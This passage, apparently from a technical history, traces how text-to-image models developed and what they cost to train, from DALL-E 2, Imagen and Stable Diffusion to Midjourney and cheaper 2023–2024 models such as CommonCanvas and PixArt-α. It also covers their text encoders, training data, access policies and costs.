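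Conwell and Ullman concluded that DALL-E 2 gets a relation right mainly when its training data contained many such scenes. The prompts were odd because they were random combinations, so the 22% understates how well the model did on ordinary requests. But a system that had learned what "touching" means should not do eight times worse when the prompt mentions an iguana instead of a bowl.

A related flaw was that a single word in the prompt could affect more than one thing in the picture. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) demonstrates this with prompts chosen to provoke it, so it does not show how common the flaw was.

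### Imagen: a language model as the text encoder

Google's Imagen has no prior and no CLIP. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, describe a simpler chain:

1. The encoder of T5-XXL, the largest version of Google's T5, turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, one for each token. It has 4.6 billion parameters, and Imagen's training leaves them unchanged.
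2. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Its attention layers can look up any token of the prompt.
3. A model with 600 million parameters enlarges the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, and one with 400 million enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024. Both also read the prompt.

When the team averaged the sequence of embeddings into one, the images' realism and their match to the captions both got noticeably worse. A sequence has separate places for the two objects in "a black apple and a green backpack", and T5 can adjust each word's embedding to the words around it.

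The models that enlarged the images were trained on small images with added noise and received the noise level as an input, so they learned to repair flaws in the small images instead of copying them.

Saharia and colleagues trained Imagen on about 460 million pairs from Google's internal datasets and the roughly 400 million in LAION-400M. They trained each of the three diffusion models for 2.5 million updates of 2,048 pairs each, or 5.1 billion examples, about six passes through the data. They used 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the 64-pixel model and 128 for the models that enlarged its images. The team saw no overfitting and thought longer training might still have helped.

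### Dynamic thresholding

Strong guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better but oversaturates the colours. Saharia and colleagues found that this happens because strong guidance pushes the model's predicted pixel values outside the training pictures' range of −1 to 1. The next step then starts from a kind of picture that the model wasn't trained on, and the errors build up.

Cutting every pixel value off at −1 and 1 prevents the worst failures, such as blank images, but many pixels end up at the limits and detail disappears. At each step, dynamic thresholding instead finds a number s that is larger than nearly all the absolute pixel values, for instance 99.5% of them. If s is greater than 1, it cuts the values off at −s and s, then rescales the picture by dividing every value by s.

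Suppose s is 2, and three pixels have the values 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. A plain cutoff gives 0.6, 1 and 1, so the second and third pixels become identical. Dynamic thresholding gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three remain different. With this change, Imagen could use much stronger guidance than earlier models and still produce natural-looking pictures. It takes only a few lines of code and needs no retraining.

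### DrawBench

Raters found that Imagen's pictures matched MS-COCO captions nearly as well as the dataset's own photographs did, scoring them 91.4 out of 100, compared with 91.9 for the photographs. They chose Imagen's picture as the more realistic one about 39% of the time, or 44% when the captions didn't mention people. Because the caption-match scores were so close to those of real photographs, MS-COCO could no longer separate good models on that measure, so the Imagen team wrote a harder test.

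DrawBench has 200 prompts in 11 categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Colours | "A yellow book and a red vase." |
| Counting | "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass." |
| Positions | "A car on the left of a bus." |
| Conflicting | "A horse riding an astronaut." |
| Text | "A sign that says 'Text to Image'." |
| Descriptions | "A mechanical or electrical device for measuring time." |
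| Rare words | "Octothorpe." |
| Misspellings | "Tcennis rpacket." |
| From DALL-E's paper | "A triangular purple flower pot." |
| From Marcus and colleagues | "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring." |
| From Reddit | "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." |

For each prompt, a rater sees eight randomly generated pictures from each of two models and says which set looks better and which fits the prompt better. Each category has 25 raters.

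Raters preferred Imagen to the public version of DALL-E 2 in all 11 categories for image quality and in seven for caption match. Imagen's lead was especially large for colours, positions and text, which is consistent with the faults OpenAI had found in DALL-E 2. Raters also preferred Imagen to GLIDE in ten categories for quality and eight for caption match. GLIDE was considerably better than DALL-E 2 at assigning colours, so CLIP's image embedding seems to have made colour assignment worse. All the models struggled to depict a horse riding an astronaut.

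Google wrote the test and ran it on its own model, and each category has few prompts. The comparison also doesn't show why Imagen won, because the two models differed in several ways. Imagen had trained on more than three times as many image-caption pairs as the version of DALL-E 2 in OpenAI's paper, and it used different networks and stronger guidance.

### What the text encoder contributed

Saharia and colleagues' comparison of text encoders is better evidence on this point because they kept the rest of the system the same. They tried several sizes of T5, two sizes of the older language model BERT, and CLIP's text encoder. Larger versions of T5 produced more realistic pictures that matched the prompt better. Enlarging the 64-pixel image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also helped, but less.

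The paper shows these results as curves and gives no number for the gain. The comparison also favours the text side, because the largest T5 version is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, while the image networks differ by a factor of less than seven. But a larger frozen encoder adds almost no computation to training, since the program can compute each caption's embeddings once and store them, whereas a larger image network requires more computation at every update.

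T5-XXL and CLIP did about equally well on MS-COCO, measured by FID and by CLIP's own score for caption match. The team trained a billion-parameter image model with each encoder and asked people to compare the pictures the models made from DrawBench prompts. People preferred the T5-XXL model's pictures for caption match in all 11 categories. A short caption for an ordinary photograph probably doesn't need a language model, but "a panda making latte art" requires the encoder to represent who is doing what.

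T5-XXL is also many times larger than CLIP's text encoder, so this test cannot show how much of the benefit comes from training on text alone and how much comes from size.

### Web text, a second stock

T5 had learned by filling in missing words in about 800 gigabytes of text that Google extracted from Common Crawl, the archive LAION also searched for images. If captions average 60 characters, those in Imagen's training data total about 50 gigabytes, roughly a sixteenth as much. T5's text also consisted of whole pages with full sentences rather than fragments like "sun snow dog".

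This text had been accumulating on the web for as long as the pictures had, and Google had already trained a model on it for other purposes. T5's encoder contains about 60% of the parameters in the complete Imagen system, and the Imagen team needed no image-caption pairs or training compute for them. This is close to a pure case of an overhang, in which the existing resource was a trained model instead of raw data.

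Text-to-image systems had used existing language models before Imagen. XMC-GAN used BERT as its text encoder in 2021, and the volunteers behind DALL-E mini used BART. Imagen's contribution was to try much larger language models and measure how much they helped.

Google's Parti also followed long prompts, but it did not depend on a text-only language model. Pretraining its text encoder had made little difference. Parti trained the encoder together with a much larger image generator on billions of examples, which may have made up for the missing web text.

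### Why access was limited

Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo, and Saharia and colleagues gave several reasons. People could use the model for harassment and misinformation. Its training data included LAION-400M, and the team cited the 2021 audit of that dataset. In the team's small tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than other things. The team did publish DrawBench's prompts, so others could run the same test.

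OpenAI had similar worries but chose to give people access gradually. It removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, blocked prompts that broke its rules, and took steps to keep the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Jang (2022) explained in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI started with a small group of users to learn what the system could and could not do. It also asked these users not to share realistic pictures that included faces.

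By 18 May, users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the downloaded or shared ones as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or at most about 450 images. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had picked many of the users and could count only the violations its filters caught.

OpenAI also started charging with the July beta. Users got 50 free prompts in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI made its filters more robust before dropping the waiting list.

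Restricting access to the model could not undo the effect of announcing it. OpenAI acknowledged in its risk assessment that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest more in similar technology, as quoted in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database.

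## Stable Diffusion and Midjourney: lower costs and public release

Within five months of DALL-E 2's announcement, two much smaller companies, Midjourney and Stability AI, had opened image generators to the public. Both projects were under way before the announcement. Midjourney's first version dates from February 2022, and Stable Diffusion is based on latent diffusion, a method published in December 2021.

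### Diffusion on a compressed picture

Ordinary diffusion takes a lot of computation because the network processes every pixel at every step. Rombach and colleagues wrote that training the most powerful diffusion models often took hundreds of GPU-days, and that generating 50,000 pictures for a test took about five days on an A100, then Nvidia's best data-centre GPU.

Much of this effort goes into details that people can't see, since most of the data in a digital image records tiny variations in texture. A diffusion model can give such details little weight in its loss, but the network still has to run on all the pixels. Latent diffusion gets rid of the details first:

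1. An encoder compresses each training picture into a small grid of numbers, called a latent.
2. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from latents, in the same way that other diffusion models learn to remove it from pixels.
3. To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the noise step by step. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels, which it only has to do once.

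Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses a picture into a grid, called a latent, that is 8 times smaller on each side and holds four numbers per cell. A 512 by 512 picture has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values and its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so the diffusion model works on 48 times fewer numbers.

Each cell covers an 8-by-8-pixel patch, as in DALL-E's autoencoder, but holds four ordinary numbers instead of one codebook entry. Rombach and colleagues reconstructed real photographs from such latents with an FID of 0.90, slightly better than the 1.14 of their best codebook version at the same compression.

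The team trained the autoencoder separately and without captions, so one autoencoder can serve many diffusion models.

### How the prompt gets in

The prompt reaches the image network through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into one embedding for each token. The image network then computes a query for each position in the latent, and a key and a value for each token. All of these are lists of numbers. The better a query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the network adds at that position:

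Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of a query, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt is "a dog on a beach", and a position near the middle of the picture has a score of 3 for "dog", 1 for "beach" and 0 for each of the other three words. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1 for each of the other three, which add up to 25.8. Dividing each exponential by this total gives "dog" a weight of 0.78, "beach" 0.11 and each of the other words 0.04. This part of the picture will mostly depend on the word "dog", while a position near the bottom edge might give more weight to "beach".

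Cross-attention also works with inputs other than text. Rombach and colleagues trained another model that took a list of labelled boxes, each marking where an object should go.

### How much compression is best

To find a good compression factor, the team trained six models of about 390 million parameters on ImageNet, each for two million steps on a single A100. The last column of the table shows how well the autoencoder alone restores real photographs (lower is better).

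| Compression factor | Grid for a 256-pixel picture | Pictures per training step | FID of restored photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain pixels) | 256 × 256 | 7 | |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 9 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 40 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 112 | 5.15 |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 112 | 31.83 |

Downsampling factors of 4 to 16 worked best. With factors of 1 and 2, the models learned slowly, and with a factor of 32, the pictures soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much detail. After two million training steps, the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points better than the pixel model's.

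The models trained for the same number of steps, but the factor-8 model processed 128 million examples and the pixel model only 14 million, because a GPU has room for more latents than full pictures. This is an advantage for a group with one GPU, but it means that the 38 points don't measure how much better a model learns from the same examples. The team also compared the models after equal GPU time and got similar results.

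One test compared latent and pixel models with networks of equal size on inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture). The latent models got through the training data at least 2.7 times as fast, and their FID after six passes was about 15 or 16, compared with 24.7 for the pixel model. Their speed advantage was larger when generating pictures, at nearly five times as many per second at 512 by 512 pixels.

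Another comparison covers the best models from the period, with training times in days on one V100 GPU. Rombach's team counted one A100 day as 2.2 V100 days.

| Model, ImageNet at 256 pixels | Training (V100 days) | FID | Pictures per second on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel diffusion, guided | 962 | 4.59 | 0.07 |
| Pixel diffusion on small pictures, then enlarged | 349 | 3.85 | |
| Latent diffusion, factor 4, guided | 271 | 3.60 | 0.4 |

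Latent diffusion needed less than a third of the training time of plain pixel diffusion. But generating a small picture and enlarging it, as GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen did, saved almost as much. Latent diffusion took 300 days, including 29 to train the autoencoder, and the enlarging method took 349. These numbers don't support the common idea that latent diffusion made training many times cheaper than its rivals' methods, though it may have a bigger advantage at higher resolutions.

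Rombach and colleagues warned that the autoencoder's compression could limit performance on tasks that need fine accuracy, and that their model still generated images more slowly than a GAN.

### From the Munich model to Stable Diffusion

The team's text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters and generated images of 256 by 256 pixels. It trained for 390,000 steps of 680 pairs, or 265 million examples, which is less than one full pass through LAION-400M. With guidance, its FID on MS-COCO was close to GLIDE's. The team published its code and pretrained models.

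Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, two members of the team, led the work on the successor. Esser had moved to Runway, which makes video-editing software, and Rombach was in the CompVis research group at LMU Munich. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the open research group EleutherAI, LAION and Stability AI's own staff supported them. Stability AI also supplied the computing power. Its lead developer for generative models was Katherine Crowson, whose VQGAN+CLIP notebooks had been very popular a year earlier.

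| | Latent diffusion model | Stable Diffusion, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 |
| Training data | LAION-400M | English pairs from LAION-5B |
| Examples processed, counting repeats | 265 million | 2.4 billion |
| Text encoder | Trained together with the image network | CLIP's, left unchanged |

Stable Diffusion's image network had 860 million parameters, according to CompVis. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* credits Google's Imagen paper with the idea of switching to a fixed, pretrained text encoder. Stable Diffusion keeps CLIP's separate embeddings for the tokens of the prompt, while DALL-E 2's prior compresses the prompt into a single image embedding.

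Training went from many ordinary pictures to fewer attractive ones:

| Stage | Steps | Picture size | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237,000 | 256 | LAION-5B's English pairs |
| 2 | 194,000 | 512 | 170 million pairs whose pictures measure at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels |
| 3 | 515,000 | 512 | Pictures with a high predicted beauty score and probably no watermark |
| 4 | 225,000 | 512 | A newer selection by beauty score, with 10% of captions deleted for guidance |

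Each step used 2,048 pairs, so the first stage covered about 485 million examples, roughly a fifth of LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs. Almost two thirds of all the steps used pictures that a program had selected for their looks. LAION had built this program, a small model on top of CLIP, partly on ratings from Stable Diffusion's first testers. Stable Diffusion thus depended on CLIP to filter the pairs, select the attractive ones and encode the prompt.

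### What the training cost

CompVis reports 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 A100s, or just over 24 days. This agrees with Stability AI's statement that training took place "over the last month". According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the market price of the training at $600,000, which works out to $4 per GPU-hour.

Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives a cost of about $300,000, also from Mostaque. A 50% discount on the hourly rate would explain the difference, and a large customer might well have got one. Neither figure seems to include salaries, data or the many smaller experiments before the final run. A few months later, Mosaic, a startup that specialises in efficient training, worked out how to train a similar model for $160,000, and by May 2023 for less than $50,000.

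This is harder to compare with the large companies' models, because the papers on DALL-E and Imagen give the number of chips and training steps but not the training time.

| System | What its developers disclosed | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best version | 256 V100s for 12 days | 74,000 V100-hours |
| DALL-E | 1,024 V100s, 430,000 steps | Not published |
| GLIDE | Roughly the same compute as DALL-E | Not published |
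| ruDALL-E Kandinsky | 20,352 GPU-days | 490,000 V100-hours |
| Imagen | 256 TPU v4 chips for the main model, 2.5 million steps | Not published |
| DALL-E 2 | | About 1 million A100-hours, by Mostaque's guess |
| Stable Diffusion | 256 A100s | 150,000 A100-hours, or about 330,000 V100-hours |
| Midjourney | 3 to 20 training runs per model | About $50,000 per run |

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so DALL-E's training, with 12 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens, took an estimated 4 × 10²² operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If Stable Diffusion's training achieved a third of that rate, which would be fairly typical, its 150,000 A100-hours amounted to about 5.6 × 10²² operations.

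Either estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, Stable Diffusion seems to have needed about as much computation as DALL-E had 20 months earlier, and therefore about as much as GLIDE. It produced much better pictures than DALL-E, with four times as many pixels as either model. Only the comparison with DALL-E 2 suggests a large reduction in computation, and it relies on a guess by Mostaque, a competitor. His figure also includes DALL-E 2's CLIP model and enlarging models, while Stable Diffusion used a CLIP model that had already been trained.

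What had changed more was who could pay. As The Decoder pointed out, many companies can afford $600,000.

### The release of 22 August 2022

Stability AI first gave the weights to researchers who asked for them, and let others try the model in a beta test. The company counted more than 10,000 testers, who made 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each. DALL-E 2 had about 150 times as many users in September, but they made only slightly more images a day. Testers are unusually keen, but OpenAI's users also had to pay after their first few prompts.

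On 22 August the company released the model's weights to the public. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." Anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the model at home without waiting in a queue or paying per picture.

This was possible because the model was small. At two bytes per parameter, its image network takes up 1.7 gigabytes, compared with 24 for DALL-E's transformer. The program also needs memory for its calculations, and the small latents reduce that amount. Stability AI had announced a requirement of "under 10 GB" of graphics memory. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* listed 6.9 gigabytes, and The Decoder soon reported 5.1. Many gaming cards of the time had 8 gigabytes or more.

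People without such a card could use Stability AI's website, which charged about $12 for 1,000 prompts. That is 1.2 cents per prompt, compared with 13 cents for DALL-E 2 and 5 cents on Midjourney's cheapest plan. (Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt.)

Stable Diffusion's licence permitted commercial use but banned certain harmful uses, and anyone who shared the model had to pass on these conditions. The software included a classifier that removed objectionable pictures. Both measures depended on users' cooperation, since users could adjust the classifier and nobody could see what they did on their own computers. The website blocked prompts for sexual or violent images, but the local version did not.

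Rombach and Esser were more cautious in the model card than Stability AI was in its announcement. They wrote that the model was for research only and not fit for use in products without further safety measures, because LAION-5B contained adult material. They also wrote that the model couldn't produce legible text, often drew faces badly, had trouble with prompts like "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", and worked much less well in languages other than English.

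### What people built on the open weights

Several of the most popular additions let a user teach the model something new from a few photographs. In August 2022 Rinon Gal and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Nvidia published textual inversion, which teaches a model a new word from three to five pictures of something, such as a particular toy. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches only for an embedding that makes the model draw that toy. The user can put the new word into any prompt. Gal's team developed the method on Rombach's 1.45-billion-parameter model, before Stable Diffusion was public.

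DreamBooth, which Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google and Boston University published in the same month, changes the model's weights instead. It links the new subject to a rare word. If the subject is someone's dog, training also uses pictures of other dogs generated by the original model, so that the model can still generate other dogs afterward. Ruiz's team demonstrated the method on Imagen, which nobody outside Google could use. Within weeks, independent programmers had adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, and by the end of the year apps were selling portraits made from a customer's selfies.

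ControlNet followed in February 2023. Lvmin Zhang and colleagues at Stanford wanted to let users specify a composition with an outline, a depth map or a posed stick figure. They froze Stable Diffusion and trained a copy of some of its layers to use this extra input. The copy connects to the original through layers whose weights start at zero, so it has no effect at first, and training can add the new ability without damaging what the model already does.

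Most users never worked directly with the code. A programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111 published a free browser-based interface for Stable Diffusion, and others wrote extensions for it.

All three methods need access to a model's weights or at least its internal layers, so people who could only type prompts into DALL-E 2's website couldn't have developed them there. OpenAI could have added such features itself, but it was careful with pictures of real people, and training a model on someone's photographs makes it easy to produce fake ones of that person.

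### Midjourney

David Holz founded Midjourney in August 2021, according to Fortune (2023). He had earlier co-founded Leap Motion, which made hand-tracking sensors. On its website, Midjourney describes itself as a "small self-funded team" with 11 full-time staff. Its advisers included Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, and the chip designer Jim Keller.

Midjourney had no app of its own in 2022. People joined its Discord server, typed a prompt into a chat channel, and got a grid of four pictures that others in the channel could see. Holz thought people were more creative in a group and could inspire each other. Using Discord also spared the tiny company from building a website, and newcomers could learn to write prompts by watching others. In the open beta, everyone got 25 free prompts, and a subscription for unlimited use cost $30 a month, The Decoder reported.

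The pictures changed a good deal within the year. The descriptions in this table come from Midjourney's *Legacy Features*:

| Version | Introduced | Size of first pictures | Midjourney's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2022 | 256 × 256 | Very abstract and painterly, low coherency |
| 2 | April 2022 | 256 × 256 | Creative, colourful and painterly, low coherency |
| 3 | July 2022 | 256 × 256 | Highly creative compositions, moderate coherency |
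| Test models | August 2022 | 512 × 512 | Strong artistic influence, for gathering feedback |
| 4 | November 2022 | 512 × 512 | More knowledge of creatures, places and objects; complex prompts with several characters |

The Decoder's reviewer thought in the summer of 2022 that Midjourney couldn't match DALL-E 2's consistency or photorealism but produced appealing art. A painterly style also makes mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, less noticeable than they would be in a photograph.

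Midjourney calls itself a research lab, but it published no paper about any of these models. It said only that version 4 had an entirely new codebase and architecture and was trained on a new cluster. Some old settings suggest how the earlier versions worked. One started all four pictures from the same random noise, and another stopped the process early, which gave softer, less detailed pictures. Both are what one would expect from a diffusion model. A retired setting called "newclip" suggests that CLIP also played some part. The test models came out in the same month as Stable Diffusion and had the same picture size. Stable Diffusion's licence would have allowed Midjourney to use the weights, but Midjourney's list of versions doesn't mention them.

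Holz was more open about money. The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO* quotes him as saying that one training run cost about $50,000 and that a model needed between 3 and 20 runs. A finished model would cost between $150,000 and $1 million, in the same range as Stable Diffusion. Holz also said the company was already profitable without investors.

Midjourney needed far more hardware to generate its pictures than a company of its size could have bought. Holz mentioned about 10,000 servers, and told PC Gamer in *One day consoles will have a 'giant AI chip'* that Midjourney ran in the cloud on GPU servers worth about $40,000 each. If all 10,000 were of that kind, they would have cost $400 million. Midjourney rented them, so it could pay for its computing out of subscriptions as it grew.

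Holz is also the source of what is known about the training data. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Founder Admits to Using a ‘Hundred Million’ Images Without Consent* (2022) quotes a September 2022 Forbes interview in which he called the data "a big scrape of the internet" and said that Midjourney trained on published open datasets, as everyone did. LAION's datasets were by far the largest open ones, so Midjourney very likely used them, though Holz doesn't name any datasets in the quoted passages.

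Holz said in an interview that the company had not sought artists' consent, and argued that there was no way to trace a hundred million pictures to their owners. Artists who came across the interview that December were furious. One objected that Photoshop embeds copyright and contact details in every picture they process. Those details would help trace some files, but many pictures on the web no longer carry them. Artists could neither opt out of the training data nor stop people from using their names in prompts.

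### Why they could follow so quickly

Cheaper training helped most at the research stage, where Rombach's group tested its six compression factors on one GPU each, which a university can afford. It mattered less for the final run. Even if plain pixel diffusion had cost three times as much, or about $1.8 million at Mostaque's price, Stability AI could probably have paid for it, since it later announced $101 million in funding. The compact model was more useful afterwards, when people wanted to run it on their own graphics cards.

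Open data probably saved more time than cheaper training did. LAION's downloads alone had taken four to six months, and Stable Diffusion came out only five months after LAION-5B. Esser and Rombach would have been very unlikely to release it in August 2022 if they had needed to collect the image-caption pairs themselves. Midjourney perhaps saved even more, because its team of ten would have had to take people away from other work.

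OpenAI's release of CLIP's weights also helped. Training CLIP had taken the equivalent of about 34,000 A100-hours, more than a fifth of what Stable Diffusion needed, and 400 million image-caption pairs that nobody else had. Publishing Stable Diffusion's own weights explains how quickly other people improved the model, but not why it arrived so soon.

Published papers also sped things up. Stable Diffusion came out with a frozen text encoder only three months after the Imagen paper.

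## How many pairs a model needs, and how good the captions must be

The best image generators of 2022 trained on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs or more, but their developers had published little evidence that the models needed so many. From 2023 on, several teams trained comparable models on between 25 and 70 million images. Most of these images had captions written by another model instead of alt-text. The teams also reused parts of models that had been trained on far more pairs, so their results don't show that a lab in 2021 could have done the same.

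### Stable Diffusion 2 with fewer pairs

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of how many pairs a model needs. They trained the network of Stable Diffusion 2, the successor to the first public version, on the 1.1 billion English LAION pairs they could still download, and on random subsets of 90 million, 10 million and 1 million.

On MS-COCO, the models trained on 10 million and 90 million pairs had about the same FID as the one trained on 1.1 billion. Only the model trained on 1 million pairs had a worse score. Google's CC12M, released in 2021, is larger than the 10-million-pair subset.

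There are reasons for caution. MS-COCO shows ordinary scenes, which even a small sample of the web covers well. Stable Diffusion 2 encodes its prompts with the text encoder of OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP trained on LAION's pairs, so even the model trained on 10 million pairs used an encoder already trained on a much larger collection. Gokaslan and colleagues also suspected that the image network was too small to benefit from more data.

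### CommonCanvas: open photographs with new captions

Gokaslan's team wanted a model that avoided the copyright disputes over LAION. They downloaded the Flickr photographs listed in YFCC100M again, at high resolution, and dropped those whose licences forbid adaptations. This left 67 million images, of which 26 million are also licensed for commercial use. Only about 31% came with any text, often just a title or a web address.

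BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, wrote captions for all of the pictures in about 1,120 A100-hours, less than 1% of the GPU time used to train Stable Diffusion. Its captions are short but relevant. For one LAION picture with the alt-text "Latest 1PC Transparent Gradient Color Voile Window Curtain", BLIP-2 wrote "A living room with a white couch and curtains".

Raters then compared the CommonCanvas models with the public Stable Diffusion 2 on prompts from PartiPrompts:

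| CommonCanvas model | Images | Preferred to Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, commercial licences only | 26 million | 37% |
| Small, all licences | 67 million | 38% |
| Large, all licences | 67 million | No significant difference |

More than doubling the number of photographs hardly changed the result. To match Stable Diffusion 2, the team needed a network with 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as the older model has. They trained it on a collection only about 3% as large as LAION's English pairs.

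The new captions also leave out names. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and a generator trained on such captions is unlikely to learn what "Snoopy" means. CommonCanvas was worse than Stable Diffusion 2 at drawing celebrities, which Gokaslan and colleagues thought might be good for privacy. It also did worse on test sets of faces and paintings.

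Some names got through anyway. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by a CommonCanvas model trained only on the commercially licensed photographs. It also shows a Spider-Man picture from the training data. The model probably learned the characters from openly licensed photographs of costumes, toys or statues.

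### PixArt-α: 25 million images, many times over

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PixArt-α*, reported a model from Huawei and several universities that needed 12% of the GPU time of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained it in three stages:

1. They started with a network that could already draw ImageNet's classes, so it knew what natural images look like.
2. They taught it to follow text with 10 million photographs from SAM, a collection that Meta had built for training models to outline objects. LLaVA, a language model that can look at pictures, wrote long captions for them.
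3. They finished with 14 million attractive pictures, including 4 million from JourneyDB, a collection of images made with Midjourney.

Chen and colleagues chose SAM because LAION contains so many plain product photos from online shops. They counted the nouns in each caption to measure how much the captions tell the model:

| Images and captions | Nouns per image | Different nouns used more than 10 times |
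|---|---|---|
| LAION, alt-text | 6.4 | 210,000 |
| LAION, LLaVA's captions | 20.9 | 85,000 |
| SAM, LLaVA's captions | 29.3 | 23,000 |

LLaVA's captions for LAION's pictures contain three times as many nouns as the original web captions, but fewer than half as many distinct nouns. They describe each picture more fully but leave out much of the web captions' vocabulary, including many names.

The small number of images is also slightly misleading, because PixArt-α was trained on the same images many times. Its second stage ran for 150,000 steps of 11,392 examples each, which makes 1.7 billion examples, or about 170 passes through the 10 million photographs. Over all stages, PixArt-α processed about 3.3 billion examples, more than the 2.4 billion of Stable Diffusion 1.4, though it used fewer different images. Much of the saving in GPU time probably came from picture size, since more than 90%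 of PixArt-α's examples measured 256 by 256 pixels, while Stable Diffusion spent about 80% of its steps at 512 by 512.

PixArt-α was better at following prompts than the models of 2022. On a test of whether colours end up on the right objects, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.38 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.53 for DALL-E 2. It still had trouble with the number of objects, hands and text in images.

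### A model for $1,890

Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) cut training costs much further in *Stretching Each Dollar*. They trained their model in 2.6 days on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs.

Most of the saving comes from hiding parts of each picture. A transformer splits the compressed picture into patches, and its computation grows with their number. Sehwag's team hid 75% of the patches during most of the training. Dropping them outright makes the results much worse, because the network gets no information about most of the picture. A small extra network therefore mixes information between all the patches first, so that the remaining quarter carries some information about the rest. In a small experiment, a variant of FID was 3.8 without hiding, 16.5 with plain hiding and 5.0 with the mixing step.

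The training data consisted of 22 million real images, from datasets including CC12M and SAM, and 15 million images generated by Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. A model trained only on the real images had the same FID as the one trained on both, but often drew the wrong object. When GPT-4o compared the two models' images for PartiPrompts, it chose the model trained on both 63% of the time and the model trained only on real images 21% of the time. GPT-4o's choices are only a proxy for human ratings, but the difference is large.

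| Model | Different images | GPU time | Cost | Zero-shot FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 2 billion | 6,250 A100-days | $320,000 | 9.62 or 11.18 |
| PixArt-α | 25 million | 753 A100-days | $28,400 | 7.32 |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | 37 million | 53 A100-days | $1,890 | 12.66 |

The cost figures are approximate. Chen's team priced Stable Diffusion's GPU time at about half of what Stability AI's founder had estimated, and PixArt-α's at an even lower hourly rate. At the rate used for Stable Diffusion, PixArt-α would have cost about $38,500. One of the two FIDs for Stable Diffusion comes from Chen's paper and the other from Sehwag's.

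GenEval uses a program to check the objects, numbers, colours and positions in a picture. Sehwag's model, trained in 2024 for $1,890, scored 0.46, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.52 for DALL-E 2. By this measure, it followed prompts roughly as well as those 2022 models.

### What the cheap models borrowed

None of these three teams started from nothing:

| Model | Captions from | Text encoder from | Also borrowed |
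|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCanvas | BLIP-2 | OpenCLIP | |
| PixArt-α | LLaVA | T5 | Autoencoder from latent diffusion, ImageNet model, Midjourney's images |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | LLaVA, for SAM's images | A CLIP model from Apple | Autoencoder from Stable Diffusion XL, images from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion |

The captioners depend heavily on web pairs. BLIP-2 was trained on LAION-400M and could not have written descriptions without first learning from pairs, and LLaVA processes pictures with CLIP's image encoder. Gokaslan and colleagues, who captioned pictures with BLIP-2, compare their method to the game of telephone because a short description loses most of what was in the picture.

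Apple trained its text encoder on pairs chosen by a data filtering network, a CLIP-type model that selects good pairs from a larger collection. According to *HyperCLIP* (2024), the first such filter learned from 357 million pairs that people had checked. So a model with a budget of $1,890 that used Apple's encoder relied indirectly on a collection almost as large as CLIP's.

Autoencoders, by contrast, learn without captions, so reusing an existing one saves compute but doesn't reduce the number of pairs a model needs. Training a new one doesn't take much compute, and Chen's team did it in about 25 hours on 64 V100s. Doing without one takes more, since *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training directly on pixels converges substantially more slowly.

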